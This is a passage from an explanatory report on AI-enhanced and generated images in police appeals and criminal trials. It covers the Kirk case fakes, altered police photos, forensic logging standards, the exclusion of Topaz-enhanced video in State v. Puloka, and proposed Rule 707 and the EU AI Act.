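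How the crowd arrived at Grove's name is less certain. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher that users had "likely" put the generated face into a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web. Cooper and Farid state this as fact, but NPR reported, in the article they cite, that the origin of the name was not immediately clear. PolitiFact could not establish which accounts first shared the pictures. DiResta's explanation is plausible, because an image search can return lookalikes even when it has no picture of the right person.

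Later that month, another enhanced picture, taken from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis, changed what he appeared to be doing. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the enhancement had removed an agent's head and hands and merged a leg with a gun on the ground. Some viewers mistook the phone in Pretti's hand for a gun, according to anlen and Cizek. Credible news outlets never published the picture, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*, but it spread widely on social media.

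### Photos that police tidied up

Police have also altered photographs of people and objects that were right in front of them. In League City, Texas, jail staff took a blurry booking photo of a woman accused of organised retail theft, and nobody checked it before filing it. *League City police to review policies* (Shay, 2026) reports that an officer then sharpened it with the design program Canva. The department put the sharpened photo in press releases and on Facebook in January 2026.

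The woman was already under arrest, so the picture could not lead police to pursue someone else. It could still give the public a false idea of what she looks like before any trial. The department had no official rules on AI but said it would consider some. Its first step was to retrain jail staff to take clear photos, which deals with the cause. Because the woman was in custody, staff could have taken a second photograph, which would have recorded real detail.

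In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photo of a recovered bass guitar, a Fender worth $4,299. Commenters saw the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and put the price at $600. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which retells a report by the broadcaster RNZ, a staff member had used AI because the guitar looked "too blurry", and the tool had added the wrong logo. The edit broke the force's own AI policy.

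People noticed because the post named the guitar's brand. If the police had been trying to find the owner, the owner might have scrolled past the picture because it looked like a different, cheap guitar.

An Arkansas sheriff's office used AI to tidy the background of a drug raid photo, but the tool also changed some of the evidence on the table. The raid was genuine, but the altered photo gave people reason to doubt it. After commenters noticed the changes, the office had to insist that the drugs, guns and money were real, Police1 reported.

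### How a false picture misleads

A public appeal is much like a database search of people's memories. An inaccurate face can bring in as many names as an accurate one, but those names probably won't include the wanted person's.

A false face can also keep people from calling in useful tips. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in California, told FOX 13 News that people might not report a suspect who doesn't match a widely shared fake. This is his professional opinion. The accounts of the Kirk case include no count of the false tips that the pictures produced, and calls that people never made are even harder to count.

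Several tips naming the same person may not be independent evidence. If ten callers name the same man after seeing the same generated face, they have shown only that he resembles the picture. An investigator should ask each caller which picture they saw and whether they recognised anything else, such as the clothes.

Witnesses are a particular concern because a false face could alter what they remember. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation for mistakes in line-ups: witnesses may pick whoever is closest to their memory, even if the culprit is absent. A witness who has seen an enhanced image in the news, and now remembers the culprit with its generated chin, might therefore pick the person with that chin. The Kirk and Grove cases raise this risk, but the reports on them don't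 describe a witness making this mistake. Police can reduce the risk by taking a full description before showing a witness any picture, and by asking before a line-up what the witness has seen online.

A sharp picture can also make a reviewer too confident. The Utah sheriff's office could see the FBI's stills but preferred the Grok picture because it was clearer. Its post shows that a law enforcement agency can make the same mistake as the public, though one post isn't enough to measure how much sharpness adds to people's trust.

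A false picture can make people doubt genuine evidence, as the doubts about the Kirk arrest show. An upscaled still from a poor-quality video of Ghislaine Maxwell's deposition had a similar effect. People compared the still with other photographs of her and claimed that the woman in the video was someone else. According to anlen and Cizek, image forensics researcher Hany Farid attributed the differences to generated detail and lens distortion.

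### How well people match faces

People often make mistakes with unfamiliar faces even when no software has added false detail. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports people's accuracy on two hard tests. In one, they judge whether two pictures show the same person. The other imitates the candidate lists that passport officers check.

| Group | Pairs of faces | Candidate lists |
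|---|---|---|
| Students | 82% | 46% |
| Forensic examiners | 90% | 69% |
| "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional face recognition | 97% | 76% |

Only seven super-recognisers took part, and their lead over the examiners was not statistically significant. Even the examiners scored only 69 percent on candidate lists, so a convincing false face would make harder a task that trained people already get wrong fairly often.

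Naser and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people compared a face with ten candidates. When the right person was missing, participants wrongly chose somebody about 23 percent of the time in one study and 37 percent in the other. Judging a single pair at a time made almost no difference in the first study, where the error rate was 22 percent, but cut mistakes by more than half in the second, to 15 percent.

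One experiment tested 180 untrained people in nine groups of twenty. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50 faces, and could open a side-by-side comparison at any time. Five of the ten lists did not contain the face. On those lists, people made fewer false identifications when they saw the faces in a grid than when they saw them four in a column or one at a time.

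This result is the reverse of a well-known finding that witnesses made fewer false identifications when they saw line-up members one by one. A police force therefore can't assume that advice for witness line-ups also suits an analyst with a candidate list. The same result comes from small groups looking at clear portraits, so it is weak grounds for redesigning a system that handles CCTV faces.

Processing can help human viewers too. In *Enhancing CCTV*, a conference abstract, Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016) report that people matched pixelated faces less accurately than clear ones, and that averaging several pixelated pictures of the same person made up for the loss. But an investigator has to already know that all the pictures show the same person, since averaging pictures of two people would produce a face that belongs to neither.

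None of these experiments tested faces that a generative tool had sharpened or completed. They show how often people err without such tools, and a sharp but false face could add few further errors or many.

### Showing a reviewer the original first

A reviewer can look at the original image first and write down which features are visible and what conclusion they support. Interpolation can enlarge the original to a size similar to the enhanced version. If the reviewer changes their mind after seeing the enhanced image, the notes will show which detail persuaded them, and someone can check whether the camera recorded it.

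This works only if the reviewer hasn't already seen the enhanced version. In a case as famous as Kirk's, most potential reviewers probably had. In such cases, the notes should at least record what the reviewer saw beforehand.

Placing the original and enhanced images side by side works well for revealing added objects. DW's comparison revealed the extra watch and the altered background. Police1 reported that police in Westbrook, Maine, received hundreds of comments about an AI-altered evidence photo and found the inconsistencies by going back to the original. The method is much weaker for blurred faces, because many different faces fit the same blur. Showing several of these faces would make the uncertainty much easier to see.

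The generated parts are easy to mark when software has removed a face mask, because it invented everything in the area the mask covered. If that area were outlined, the reviewer would know to ignore the mouth and chin. A plain grey patch would be safer still, since people may find it hard to ignore a mouth they have seen. But upscaling software computes nearly every pixel, so an outline would surround the whole picture and give the reviewer no guidance.

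### Labels and public appeals

People can easily miss a small label. The Utah sheriff's office described the picture it posted as a clearer image of the suspect, even though it had a Grok watermark. Some of the other fakes had a FOX 13 News watermark, probably because Grok had copied it from a genuine broadcast image. This made the invented pictures look like news photographs.

The wording of a label also matters. The sheriff's note warned that AI enhancement could distort glasses and shirt designs and make skin look waxy, but not that the face might be that of a different person or of no real person. A reader could have concluded that the picture was a good likeness with some flaws in the clothing. An accurate label would have to say that the face should not be used to recognise anyone, which would leave little reason to publish it in an appeal.

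Labels also get lost, because anyone can crop or screenshot a picture without its caption, or separate the two images in a side-by-side display. The safest course is therefore not to publish enhanced faces of unknown suspects. Weston reported that the sheriff in Martin County adopted this rule after a public appeal over a break-in at a speedway. Westbrook's police went further and stopped using AI for any social media posts.

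Bueermann rejects the comparison some people make between these pictures and police sketches, which forces have published for decades. A sketch normally draws on the memory of somebody who saw the face, and viewers can tell from its style that it is approximate. A generated face looks like a photograph, and its added details are not based on anything anyone saw.

A grainy picture can bring in useful information. After a fatal hit-and-run in LaVale, Maryland, the sheriff's office published a surveillance still of a Subaru in which neither the number plate nor the driver was identifiable. A Facebook page then posted versions, apparently made with AI, that showed a clear plate and a person at the wheel. A lieutenant said the fakes were harming the investigation, according to the Times-News, a local newspaper. The office identified the driver two days later and credited help from the public and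 further surveillance footage, the paper reported. The real still was enough to start that search, but the fakes could have led people to look for the wrong plate.

Official practice still varies. In July 2026, a California coroner published an AI-generated face of a man who had died at a homeless shelter or while living there, hoping that somebody would recognise him (CBS News, *Sacramento County coroner uses AI-generated image to help identify unhoused man*, 2026). In November, a Canadian appeal used AI-generated videos of the country's 25 most wanted fugitives (Wright, *Canada’s most wanted list gets an AI-powered makeover*, 2026). Unlike in the Kirk case, the authorities in both cases can check tips against better evidence than the generated image. A coroner can check a suggested name against the body, and police already know who the fugitives are. A misleading likeness could still waste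 time or bring trouble to a lookalike, so such appeals should also show real photographs where they exist.

If an office has already published an enhanced image showing a false face, it should replace that image with the original and explain the mistake in the same post. It can keep a copy of the enhanced image in its records. This would have met the Utah sheriff's objection to deleting posts, and the wrong face would no longer have been shown to people still looking for the gunman.

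## Documenting an enhanced image and using it in court

A court that receives an enhanced image will want to know who made it, with what tool and after how many attempts. The examiner has to record this during the work, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. Even a careful record may not be enough to get the image admitted. In March 2024, a judge in the US state of Washington excluded a video that a defence expert had sharpened with Topaz software, and the trial went ahead with the original. In December 2025, Criminal Legal News reported no known published American decision approving a generative enhancement as trial evidence.

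### Building the record

Under ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (E2825, 2021), the examiner preserves the original, processes only a working copy, documents the steps and presents the result as a processed image. SWGDE's guide to video analysis is more detailed. Version 1.1 covered hashing, logging and review, but new casework should follow version 2.0, dated 10 December 2025, which SWGDE lists as current.

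The record starts with a hash of the original file and a matching hash of the working copy. A hash stored beside the file gives little protection, because anyone who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Giving the hash to somebody outside the laboratory is safer. A mismatch isn't proof of tampering, since exporting the same clip in another format also changes the hash. If the police only have a converted copy, the examiner should try to recover the native file, according to version 1.1 of the SWGDE guide, and warn whoever requested the work that the copy may lack information such as frame timing.

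Checking whether the file was genuine when the police collected it takes a separate examination. According to SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (2024), the examiner checks whether the video's content, context and file structure fit the information provided about it. If a shopkeeper says a clip came straight from the recorder, traces of editing software would contradict that. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (November 2025) cites the defamation case *Depp v. Heard*, in which metadata showed that somebody had imported an image into photo-editing software. Such an import is a reason to check for alterations, though it doesn't prove that anyone made them.

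Version 1.1 then calls for the examiner to log the order and settings of every process, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce and evaluate the work. The order matters because sharpening can leave a bright halo along an edge, and an upscaler run afterwards may treat the halo as part of the scene. For a trained upscaler, the log must also include the software version, the hash of the parameter file, the hardware, the random seed and any reference picture. State Crime Laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Video Enhancement* (2024) has examiners document any departure from standard settings, which would help show whether someone adjusted a tool to suit one case.

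The log should include every output, even those nobody used. Software can make it hard to delete a run by linking the entries:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ is the hash function, and each value $h_i$ depends on the one before it. If someone deletes the seventh of twenty runs, every value from the seventh onwards changes. If the software immediately sends each value to an outside party, the deletion will be obvious. The log still can't include runs made on another computer.

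A second examiner should then repeat the work. ASTM's test is whether a comparably trained person can understand the steps and "extract comparable information from the image". It doesn't require identical pixels. For an upscaler that starts from random noise, this calls for two kinds of rerun. One uses the original seed and shows whether the filed image really came from the tool. The other uses new seeds, which the second examiner chooses, and shows whether the finding depends on chance. If a tool draws an "8" in 70 percent of runs and a "B" in the rest, the chance of ten new runs all giving an "8" is

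$$0.7^{10}\approx 2.8\%$$

Ten matching results would therefore be good evidence that the tool has a strong tendency to produce an "8" from this footage, but not that the true character is an "8". Version 1.1 also recommends that a comparably trained analyst independently review any opinions, and states that "inconclusive" may be the only appropriate answer.

Finally, the examiner has to present the result without misleading anyone. SWGDE advises examiners to have the images from before and after enlargement ready in court and to prepare exhibits at a known magnification. Otherwise, the courtroom screen may resize the picture by an unknown method. Some televisions and graphics cards now include trained upscalers, so even an unenhanced original could gain hallucinated detail when shown to the jury.

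The State Crime Laboratory's final video starts with the finished result and works back to the original. This makes each step easy to trace, but viewers see the most heavily processed version first. For an image from a trained upscaler, showing the original first would be better.

Each step can reveal some kinds of tampering and not others:

| Step | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
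| Hash at collection | Later changes to the file | Changes made in the camera or recorder |
| Authentication examination | Edits that leave traces in the picture or file | A faint change made before the recorder compressed the video |
| Hash of the upscaling model | A different model from the one the laboratory tested | A backdoor in the developer's own copy |
| Log of all outputs | Choosing one favourable result from many | Runs on another computer |
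| Rerun with the same seed | Retouching after upscaling | Altered footage or an altered model |
| Original shown alongside | Added objects and other large changes | One false stroke in a blurred character |

A false image can therefore come with a complete and accurate record. ASTM also tells examiners to avoid artefacts that add misleading information, which is the hardest of its rules for a trained upscaler to meet. The examiner often can't tell which details the upscaler hallucinated, so even thorough notes can't show that an image complies.

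### The video in State v. Puloka

In 2021, a shooting outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, killed three people and injured three others. A witness filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder. Puloka claimed self-defence, and his lawyers argued that the video would show him trying to calm the situation before he had to shoot, according to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*.

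The Snapchat video was blurred and blocky, so the defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, to improve it. He processed it with Topaz Video AI and then with Adobe Premiere Pro, and testified that Topaz had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar* reported that he used at least one AI tool on seven videos in all.

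Racherbaeumer acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He didn't know whether the tool used generative AI or what videos Topaz Labs had trained it on, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. He couldn't say whether forensic video analysts used it. Topaz Labs "strongly" advises against using its software for forensic or legal purposes, according to *Washington state judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video as evidence*, NBC News Clone's adaptation of NBC's report.

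The prosecution's expert was Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who also teaches at the FBI National Academy, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024). Casebriefs reports that he appeared in court about 300 times in ten years, split roughly evenly between the two sides. Fredericks testified that Topaz had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold. Bicubic interpolation by the same factor would have calculated as many. His more specific objections were that objects in the enhanced video had changed shape and colour, and that the tool had removed information as well as adding it.

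He also said that enhancing the video had destroyed evidence of how the phone compressed it. Compressed video stores some frames whole and builds the others from changes to earlier or later frames. An examiner who knows which frames were stored whole and which were built from others can work out whether part of a picture was newly recorded or copied from another frame. In a video of a shooting, an arm may appear to stay still only because the compression repeated an old patch of the image. An examiner could investigate this in the original file but not in the Topaz version.

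Fredericks contrasted Topaz with standard interpolation methods such as bicubic, which give reproducible results in several programs. He named Premiere Pro as one of those programs, so the defence's use of Adobe software wasn't in itself the problem. He also told the court that SWGDE had cautioned against using AI enhancement tools like Topaz in forensic work. SWGDE's resizing guide is milder. It only advises caution with machine-learning methods in general and names no software.

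The defence called the objections "exaggerated and overblown", according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

### Why the judge excluded it

Judge Leroy McCullough applied the Frye test, named after a 1923 case, which requires a party offering evidence from a novel scientific method to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The result depended largely on which community he chose, and he held that it was forensic video analysts. Topaz was popular with film-makers, but its commercial success didn't persuade him, according to *Artificial . . . evidence?*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris.

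McCullough found that forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the defence had offered no appellate decision approving such a video and no publication supporting the use of one at trial. The defence also had no validation tests, according to Criminal Legal News.

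McCullough also gave reasons that did not depend on general acceptance. He found that the video failed Washington's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* quotes his order as saying that the video did not show "with integrity what actually happened". He concluded that any small value it had as evidence was substantially outweighed by the risk that it would mislead the jury, muddle the eyewitness testimony and start a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

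The original remained in evidence, and Matt Nodel, another defence expert, could still base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the judge sentenced him to life without parole that June. No appellate court had reversed the ruling on the video by December 2025.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Puloka* is a trial court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. The evidence in favour of the tool was also unusually weak. A forensic examiner who had tested a fixed version of an upscaler on footage from the same type of phone, and kept every output, would have given the judge much more to consider. The court's finding about reproducibility would still be a problem, because repeating Topaz's output would require at least the same version of the software.

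Most US states and the federal courts have replaced Frye with the Daubert standard, from a 1993 Supreme Court case. SWGDE's November 2025 paper summarises it as five considerations: general acceptance, peer review, testing, a known error rate and standards for using the method. A judge can therefore give general acceptance less weight than good test results.

An upscaler could do reasonably well on some of the other factors. Laboratories can test it, and researchers have published many papers on the models behind such tools, although mostly using clean photographs. The error rate is harder to establish. In a dispute over whether a man was holding a phone or a gun, the examiner would need to know how often the tool makes a phone look like a gun in similar footage, and a high average PSNR does not show that.

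Under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, the party offering the evidence has to show that it is more likely than not the product of reliable methods. The judge decides whether the method is reliable enough to present to a jury, and a tool doesn't qualify just because it gets 51 percent of characters right. An appeal court will normally overturn the judge's decision only for abuse of discretion, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same upscaler and both be upheld.

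It mattered to McCullough that a usable original existed, according to Duane Morris. Deciding whether to admit an upscaled copy would be harder if a shop's recorder had overwritten the original footage and only the copy survived. Excluding the copy would leave the jury with no footage, but nobody could check it against the original. Criminal Legal News advises defence lawyers in that position to argue that the prosecution has destroyed evidence and to ask the court to exclude the enhanced version.

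### Courts have accepted other kinds of enhancement

American courts have long admitted images enhanced by conventional means. In *Commonwealth v. Auker*, a 1996 Pennsylvania case, a Chevrolet representative used enhanced images to examine a vehicle's make and model, and according to SWGDE's paper, the court properly admitted this evidence. In 2022, a federal court in Montana ruled in *United States v. Fisher* that enhanced stills were admissible as duplicates because they accurately reproduced the original. SWGDE's paper came out twenty months after *Puloka* but omits that ruling from its cases on image enhancement and gives no specific advice on trained upscalers.

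Lawyers could try to extend the reasoning in *Fisher* to an upscaled image. Under federal Rule 1003, courts generally treat a duplicate like the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or it would be unfair to admit the copy. But a duplicate has to reproduce the original accurately. Criminal Legal News argues that generatively upscaled images don't meet that requirement, because upscaling adds new detail and discards some of what the camera recorded. That seems right for an image where a false stroke could change a character. Brightening a dark picture also changes pixel values, but it doesn't use detail from other people's photographs.

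If the image isn't a duplicate, a lawyer can offer it as an expert's work, subject to the tests for expert evidence, or as a visual aid that helps explain other evidence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that AI-enhanced video should be used like an accident reconstruction. Under federal Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, an illustrative aid is not evidence and normally doesn't go into the jury room.

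That would limit how long jurors see the image, but not how convincing it looks. An animated reconstruction is obviously artificial, whereas an upscaled frame looks like a better recording. Jurors could remember a gun that the upscaler added and forget that the picture was only an aid.

### Two appeals from 2026

Two recent appeals about other forms of AI imagery suggest how courts may treat disputes over upscaling. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction based partly on a video of sexual abuse. The defendant argued that the video might be a deepfake, and the police never found the device that recorded it. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the defence had no evidence that this video had been manipulated. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and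 her recognition of these details was enough to authenticate the video.

A lawyer who suspects hidden upscaling will probably face the same demand for specific evidence. Criminal Legal News suggests looking for waxy skin, logos that change shape between frames, and glasses that blend into a face. Subtle processing may leave none of these signs, so the native file and processing log are much more useful. The reasoning in *Amyda* could also become circular if applied to an upscaled video. If a witness recognises someone by a tattoo, the court first needs to know whether the tattoo is visible in the original or only appeared after enhancement.

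An Arizona appeals court upheld a man's manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the victim (Bontke, 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence after judge relied on AI-generated victim*). The case did not involve upscaling, but it is still a reason to doubt that showing a judge a generated image is safe simply because no jury is present.

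### Rule 707 and the EU AI Act

More than 80 percent of US court cases depend to some degree on video, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025). The university's Visual Evidence Lab, which gathered experts from law, media forensics and other fields in April 2025, found that state and federal courts lack clear and consistent guidelines for storing, presenting and using video evidence.

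Proposed federal Rule 707 would fill part of the gap by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The public comment period closed in February 2026, according to HackerNoon's *When AI Enhancement Becomes Evidence*. Under the usual timetable for federal rules, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

The proposed text doesn't mention upscaling, but it could cover an upscaled image presented by a police officer who can't explain how the software made it. It would have changed little in *Puloka*, even if the case had been in federal court, because the defence had an expert and the ordinary rules for expert evidence already applied. It also wouldn't apply to an image that police use to find a suspect but never offer in court.

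The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that law-enforcement bodies use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and remote biometric identification systems, such as those used to identify a face caught on camera. The list doesn't mention image upscaling. A standalone upscaler may fall outside it because it changes the evidence without judging its reliability. There is a stronger case for including an upscaler that is part of a face recognition system.

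The Act also requires developers of systems that generate or manipulate images to mark the output in a form that software can read, which could help courts identify AI-enhanced images. However, it exempts standard editing tools, tools that don't substantially alter the input, and systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. An upscaler's developer might claim the first two exemptions, even though a small alteration to a face or number plate can be decisive. A police upscaler might qualify for the third. Courts therefore can't assume that an unmarked image hasn't been enhanced.

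### Exclude it, use it for leads or admit it?

The simplest rule would be to ban generative enhancement at trial completely. Cynthia Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett come close to this position, according to Criminal Legal News. They argue that when someone's liberty is at stake, courts should use only "glass box" systems, whose workings people can examine and interpret. Most trained upscalers would not meet this standard.

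A ban would save courts from long disputes about software, and the jury would still have the original and any interpolated enlargement. But it would also apply to defendants, who may have less access than the police to other evidence. In *Puloka*, the court excluded evidence that the defence wanted the jury to see. If researchers developed a tool that reliably distinguished a phone from a gun in a certain type of footage, a permanent ban could keep out evidence that might clear someone.

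Companies that sell conventional forensic software could benefit from a ban on consumer AI tools. Fredericks named Amped's software among the accepted programs, for example, and Amped Software's *Video Evidence Principles* advises using algorithms appropriate for forensics. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and Topaz Labs, which has the opposite interest, also warns against using its products in court.

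Some police forces might prefer to use generative images for leads only. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's video guide defines a lead as information that shouldn't be the sole basis for a charge or a submission in court. That definition would suit such a rule, but it isn't an endorsement of generative tools. According to the OSAC guidance on faces, a restored image might help a search, provided that any match decision rests on the original.

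A rule that police may use enhanced images only as leads protects the jury better than it protects the person whose name or number plate comes up. That person may face a search or an armed stop long before a judge considers the image. Calo told KING 5 that the use of AI during investigations is also a concern. The defence may never learn that the case began with an enhanced image, because the prosecution need not show it at trial. If police use an image as a lead, they should keep the same record as they would for evidence and disclose that record to the defence, so that lawyers can check whether the image influenced a witness or led police to ignore other suspects.

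Another option is to admit generative enhancement if the party offering it has validated the tool and shows the original alongside the enhanced version. Criminal Legal News, which advises defence lawyers, would require expert testimony and validation data showing that the system doesn't add false structure. Few generative upscalers could meet that standard. In *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, Newman (2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the *Puloka* ruling but expect that courts may eventually accept similar technology. Feigenson and Carney's guide for lawyers, *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, already includes a hypothetical forensic expert who uses generative AI to enhance a case's videos.

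HackerNoon's article makes a commercial case for admitting images enhanced with a "deterministic" method from the company Predictive Equations. It says the method recovers structure already in the recording and contributed to the early release of several defendants. It also says the company has worked on about fifteen investigations and court matters without a court rejecting its analysis, but it doesn't name any of the cases. According to the article, the enhanced images were only analytical aids and the original remained the evidence, so even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that a court admitted such an image as a substitute for the footage.

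The word "deterministic" is also less reassuring than it may seem, because a trained upscaler that produces the same false "8" every time is deterministic too. A buyer should ask whether the method uses parameters learned from other images, and how often it is wrong on footage like that in the case.

If an upscaler has been validated, the jury may in some cases not need to see the enhanced image. An examiner who has used the upscaler to narrow a character to "D" or "Q" can give the jury both readings, show them the original image and explain how often the method missed the true character in tests.
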